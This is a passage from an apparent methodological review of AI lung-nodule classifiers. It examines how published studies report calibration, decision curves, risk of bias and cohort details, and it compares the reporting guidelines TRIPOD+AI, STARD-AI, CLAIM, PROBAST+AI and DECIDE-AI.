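The proportions of studies lacking calibration and decision curves are probably somewhat too high, because Das used software to extract the data from the papers. In a manual check of 100 papers, the software recognised 68 of the 80 that reported some form of validation. If it missed calibration at the same rate, about 65 of the 278 studies (23%) reported it, instead of 56 (20%). The error could be larger, since the software was less reliable for single items than for broad groups. It also found no model in 32 papers, although every included paper was supposed to use one. Even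 if it had missed half of the studies that reported calibration, 60% of the 278 would still lack it.

Some studies in the map did not need to report calibration because their programs only outlined nodules or returned a label, which left no predicted risks to check. The software identified a yes-or-no diagnosis as the output in 104 papers and a nodule's probability of malignancy in 66. The map does not show how many of those 66 reported calibration, which would be the most useful figure for a hospital choosing a classifier.

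Missing numbers in published studies limited what the 2024 meta-analysis could pool. The reviewers read 69 papers in full and rejected 30 because the studies had not tested the model on outside data or compared it with a method used in practice. Many of the 17 studies they kept did not give a confusion matrix (the counts of true and false positives and negatives), so the reviewers had to reconstruct it from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. They could pool AUCs from 34 datasets but sensitivity and specificity from only 24.

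A reviewer can reconstruct the counts only if the software classified every nodule. The Mainz study included 128 malignant nodules, and one product had a sensitivity of 78% among the nodules it labelled benign or malignant. Multiplying the two would give 99 detected cancers, but the product had labelled only 66 of the 128 malignant.

The tables in Cheo and colleagues' review have similar gaps. They list an AUC for four of the eight classification studies, a sensitivity for four, and no result for one. The reviewers may have left out some results that the studies reported. According to the abstract, AI was generally more sensitive than radiologists at classifying nodules, but the average sensitivities in the tables are 80% for AI (four studies) and 84% for radiologists (three studies). With so few figures, neither conclusion has much support. The reviewers also did not extract nodule size,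 nodule type, reference standard or calibration.

Two of the reviews also assessed the risk of bias, meaning the chance that a flaw in design or analysis distorted the results. Das reports that reviewers rated 88 of the 216 studies of existing lesions (41%) as low-risk and 58 (27%) as high-risk. The other 70 did not give enough information to rate. The 2024 meta-analysis rated most of its 17 studies as low-risk except in patient selection, but it had already excluded models without an external test, and it used an older rating tool.

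### What the curves were drawn on

A study can include a calibration curve and a decision curve and still not give a hospital usable evidence. *Predictive model of malignancy probability in pulmonary nodules based on multicenter data* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model developed from 830 patients at a hospital in Nanchong, China, using age, sex and nine nodule features. Its AUC was 0.873 (95% confidence interval 0.840 to 0.906) on patients held back from the same hospital and 0.726 (0.668 to 0.784) on 330 patients from a hospital in Guang'an.

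The abstract nevertheless reports "excellent model calibration and substantial clinical benefits". Huang and colleagues did draw calibration and decision curves for the Guang'an patients, which is better than drawing them only for the original data. But they give no calibration slope, intercept or O:E ratio in the text, and they describe the Guang'an results more cautiously there than in the abstract. They write that the calibration curve shows a "good model fit" and that, within a "reasonable range" of thresholds, using the model "might" bring more benefit than treating everyone or no one. They do not specify the range.

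The fall in AUC is a reason to doubt that the calibration was excellent. If a model's predicted risks are exactly right, their spread determines the AUC, by the expected-AUC formula given earlier. An AUC of 0.726 would then mean that the predicted risks were much closer together in Guang'an than in Nanchong. If they were as widely spread as in Nanchong, the high risks must have been too high or the low ones too low. Huang and colleagues could have settled this by publishing the distribution of predicted risks at both hospitals.

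The high prevalence of cancer also limits what the decision curve can show. Every patient had a pathological diagnosis, and 587 of the 830 in Nanchong (71%) had cancer. At a 10% threshold, investigating everyone in this cohort has a net benefit of 0.67, and a perfect classifier would reach only 0.71. The curve is therefore little help with the PET-CT decision, because doctors need to know how the model performs when most nodules are benign.

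Subramanyam, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Guided Hybrid Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection and Risk Prediction*, do give a number. They report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.209. To calculate the ECE, researchers sort predictions into groups and average the gaps between predicted and observed rates:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of nodules in the group) × |observed rate − average predicted risk|

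An ECE of 0.209 means that the predictions were wrong by about 21 percentage points on average. If the error were that large near the British 10% threshold, a nodule with a predicted risk of 10% could have an actual risk of 31%. Subramanyam and colleagues describe the outputs as "generally well aligned with true malignancy likelihoods". They argue that earlier studies treated an ECE below 0.25 as acceptable, but an error of that size would be too large for any guideline threshold for nodules.

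The Brier score of 0.083 is less reassuring than it looks, because miscalibration accounts for at least half of it. A Brier score can never be lower than the square of the ECE, and here that square is 0.044.

Recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.317. But both curves come from LIDC-IDRI, so they measure agreement with radiologists' ratings, not with diagnoses. The decision curve therefore can't support the claim that the software would lead to fewer unnecessary biopsies and less overdiagnosis.

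Subramanyam and colleagues also describe training on LUNA16 and testing on LIDC-IDRI, and the reverse, as a check of robustness on different data. But LUNA16 consists of 888 of the 1,018 LIDC-IDRI scans, so the two datasets share many patients. The reported specificity at 95% sensitivity is also inconsistent, at 97.8% in the abstract and 93.8% in the results.

*Noninvasive differentiation of benign and malignant solid pulmonary nodules* presents calibration curves for its training, internal and external patients, but bases its claim of good calibration on Hosmer–Lemeshow tests with P values above 0.05. As explained earlier, such results are weak evidence of good calibration.

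### A dispute over a tool for large nodules

Hunter, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A radiomics-based decision support tool improves lung cancer diagnosis*, built a tool for large nodules. It uses radiomics, which turns an outlined nodule into measurements of its shape, brightness and texture. The data came from 502 patients in LIBRA, a British study. The tool was meant to help when the Herder risk is between 10% and 70%, the range in which British doctors consider a biopsy. The ASCO Post's *Novel AI Model Offers Potential for Earlier Lung Cancer Diagnoses* reports that the tool suggested early intervention for 18 of the 22 patients in this range whose nodules proved to be cancer.

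The 95% confidence interval for that 82% runs from about 60% to 95%, and the figure covers only patients with cancer. To decide whether to use the tool, a doctor would also need to know how many patients with benign nodules in the same range would have been sent for early intervention.

In June 2023 the journal published a challenge to the paper, Eleuteri (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*. The team's answer, *Response to A. Eleuteri* (2023), appeared online a day later. The 2022 analysis used several methods that are common in radiomics and that statisticians often argue about:

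- The researchers divided the data at random, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. This is easy to understand and exposes gross overfitting, but the result depends on a chance division and leaves less data for both tasks.
- They first tested each measurement separately for an association with cancer. A measurement that is useful only in combination with others can fail such a test, and one that passes by luck stays in.
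- They then used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, many of them to zero. LASSO limits overfitting, but when measurements are closely related, a slightly different sample can lead it to keep different ones.
- They chose cut-offs by the Youden index, which takes no account of how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy.

The team later changed part of this approach. In October 2026, Hunter, Ratnakumar and colleagues published *Radiomics machine learning models for lung cancer early diagnosis*, which reports results from 1,026 LIBRA patients, including the original 502. They replaced the random division with ten-fold cross-validation. They also dropped LASSO, citing simulations in which it was unstable, and condensed the measurements into 20 components without using the diagnosis. The new article does not cite the 2023 letters, so it's unclear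 whether the exchange prompted these changes.

The new model had an AUC of 0.91, a calibration intercept of −0.036 and a slope of 0.89. But the model also used the identity of the hospital, and the hospitals had very different patients, so these figures are less convincing than they would usually be.

| Hospital group | Patients with a malignant nodule |
|---|---|
| Royal Marsden | 122 of 122 (100%) |
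| Royal Brompton | 203 of 326 (62%) |
| Nottingham | 82 of 247 (33%) |
| Imperial | 36 of 131 (27%) |
| Guy's and St Thomas' | 8 of 58 (14%) |
| Epsom and St Helier | 6 of 53 (11%) |
| University College London | 9 of 89 (10%) |

Ranking patients only by their hospital's percentage would give an AUC of 0.80. The model can use the same differences between hospitals because it adjusts every risk by an amount specific to the hospital. These adjustments have a standard deviation of 2.11 in log odds, so the model gives the same nodule about eight times the odds of cancer at a hospital one standard deviation above the average as at an average one.

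A new hospital has no adjustment of its own, so the good intercept and slope may not hold there. Hunter and colleagues also tested how well the model ranked nodules when they held out one hospital at a time, which few studies do. The AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.91, and this range is a better guide to performance at a new hospital than the overall AUC of 0.91.

The decision-curve results also need clarification. At a 10% threshold, the 2026 article reports a net benefit of 0.33 for the model, against 0.30 for Brock, but also a sensitivity of 0% for the model. A rule that finds no cancers cannot have a positive net benefit, so the two figures must describe different rules. Hunter and colleagues consider it a weakness that all patients in the 10% and 20% risk groups had benign nodules. If this means that no patient with a predicted risk below 20% had cancer, it would be encouraging for efforts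 to avoid unnecessary tests.

### What each guideline is for

Five guidelines for medical AI cover most of the information missing from these studies. Four list what researchers should report, and the fifth, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge whether to trust the results.

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for studies that develop or test a model predicting an individual's risk, whether by regression or by a neural network. It would suit the Nijmegen studies.
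- STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of how accurately an AI test identifies a condition. It would suit the DeepFAN trial, in which the software returned a label.
- CLAIM (2020, updated in 2024) covers AI for medical images of every kind, including programs that outline organs or improve image quality. It goes into detail about image data, annotation and how researchers divided the cases.
- PROBAST+AI (2025) is a set of questions about the risk of bias in a prediction model study and how well the study applies to the reader's own question. Das used it for the 62 studies of future risk and other outcomes, and a similar tool for accuracy studies, QUADAS-3, for the other 216.
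- DECIDE-AI (2022) is for the first small-scale use of decision-support software in patient care. It covers matters such as who used the software, how often they followed its advice, and what went wrong.

A different guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers randomised trials such as SPOT IT and ARCADES.

The next table matches the main items to the checks discussed so far.

| Check | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | CLAIM | PROBAST+AI | DECIDE-AI |
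|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | setting, dates, eligibility, characteristics | the same, and how patients were sampled | data source, eligibility, characteristics of each group | whether the data suit the question | patients and users |
| Nodule size and type | only as predictors or characteristics | only as severity of disease | only as characteristics | only when judging applicability | only as characteristics |
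| Reference standard | how and when the outcome was determined | what it was and why it was chosen | the same, and how far annotators agreed | whether it was sound and the same for everyone | not its purpose |
| Nodules without a definite answer | missing data | indeterminate and missing results | missing data, analysis of failures | whether the analysis handled missing data properly | errors and malfunctions |
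| Calibration | yes | not its main purpose | choice of measures left to researchers | yes | not its purpose |
| Threshold and net benefit | how the threshold was chosen, and clinical utility if assessed | whether the threshold was fixed in advance | choice of measures left to researchers | whether the performance measures were suitable | how users acted on the output |

A study of a nodule classifier may need to follow more than one of these reporting guidelines. If a study of Optellum's score followed only STARD-AI, its report could be complete without showing whether the predicted risks were accurate. TRIPOD+AI covers that, but STARD-AI more directly covers the problem of unclassified nodules, like those in Mainz.

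Researchers can also use METRICS to score the quality of a radiomics study's methods. Kocak, Doniselli and colleagues (2025) wrote a guide to the score, with explanations and examples, because researchers needed clearer instructions to apply it properly.

### What the general guidelines leave out

None of these guidelines mentions lung nodules, so a study can follow them closely and still omit facts that change what its AUC means. The most important of these facts is the distribution of nodule size by diagnosis. In the Heidelberg cohort, malignant nodules averaged 15 millimetres and benign ones 9, and the overall average was about 12. Diameter alone would have an AUC of about 0.85 in that cohort, but about 0.5 in a size-matched cohort, which could have the same overall average. A report that gives only "mean diameter 12 mm" meets a general request for patient characteristics, but readers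 can't tell from it which kind of cohort was used.

Studies also need to report the number of nodules of each type separately for each diagnosis. Readers can tell how well nodule type alone predicted the diagnosis in the DeepFAN trial only because the researchers reported these counts.

Other omissions concern the definitions of "malignant" and "benign". A general guideline asks researchers to define the outcome, but does not specifically ask whether adenocarcinoma in situ and metastases count as malignant. It also does not say how long a nodule must be followed before it is called benign, which should be longer for ground-glass nodules. The 2026 LIBRA study is a good model. Hunter and colleagues required benign nodules to be stable for one year by volume or two years by diameter, and for four years if they were not fully solid.

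Researchers also need to explain which nodule they analysed if a patient had several. Choosing the largest, as in Heidelberg, leaves out many small ones that a radiologist would still have to assess. No general guideline requires a comparison with diameter or the Brock or Mayo model on the same nodules, although this is the easiest way to tell whether the software adds anything.

### Whether guidelines improve reporting

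The original STARD guideline is the oldest of those relevant here. Korevaar and colleagues (2015), in *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, scored 112 studies that 12 leading journals had published in 2012. The studies reported an average of 15.3 of the 25 STARD items, which was 3.4 more than studies from 2000, before STARD existed, and 1.7 more than those from 2004. Reporting clearly improved, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement was due to STARD, because journals may have become stricter for other reasons. Leading journals are also not typical of all journals.

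*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from another field. The trial covered papers on animal experiments submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*, which required a completed checklist for a randomly chosen half. No paper in either group complied fully with the ARRIVE guidelines. Asking authors for a checklist therefore seems to achieve little unless editors or reviewers check it against the paper.

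The first TRIPOD guideline, published in 2015, already recommended reporting calibration alongside discrimination. Every study in Das's map of the nodule literature dates from 2016 or later, yet only about one in five reported calibration. The map doesn't give a count for each year, so it cannot show whether reporting is improving. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI are too recent to have influenced most of these studies.

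Better compliance would also not have prevented the problems with the curves. Subramanyam and colleagues reported calibration with a number, a plot and a comparison before and after correction. Because they published the value of 0.209, readers can see that the predictions were poor, which is what a reporting guideline is meant to achieve. A reviewer or editor has to object to the paper's description of that result as good.
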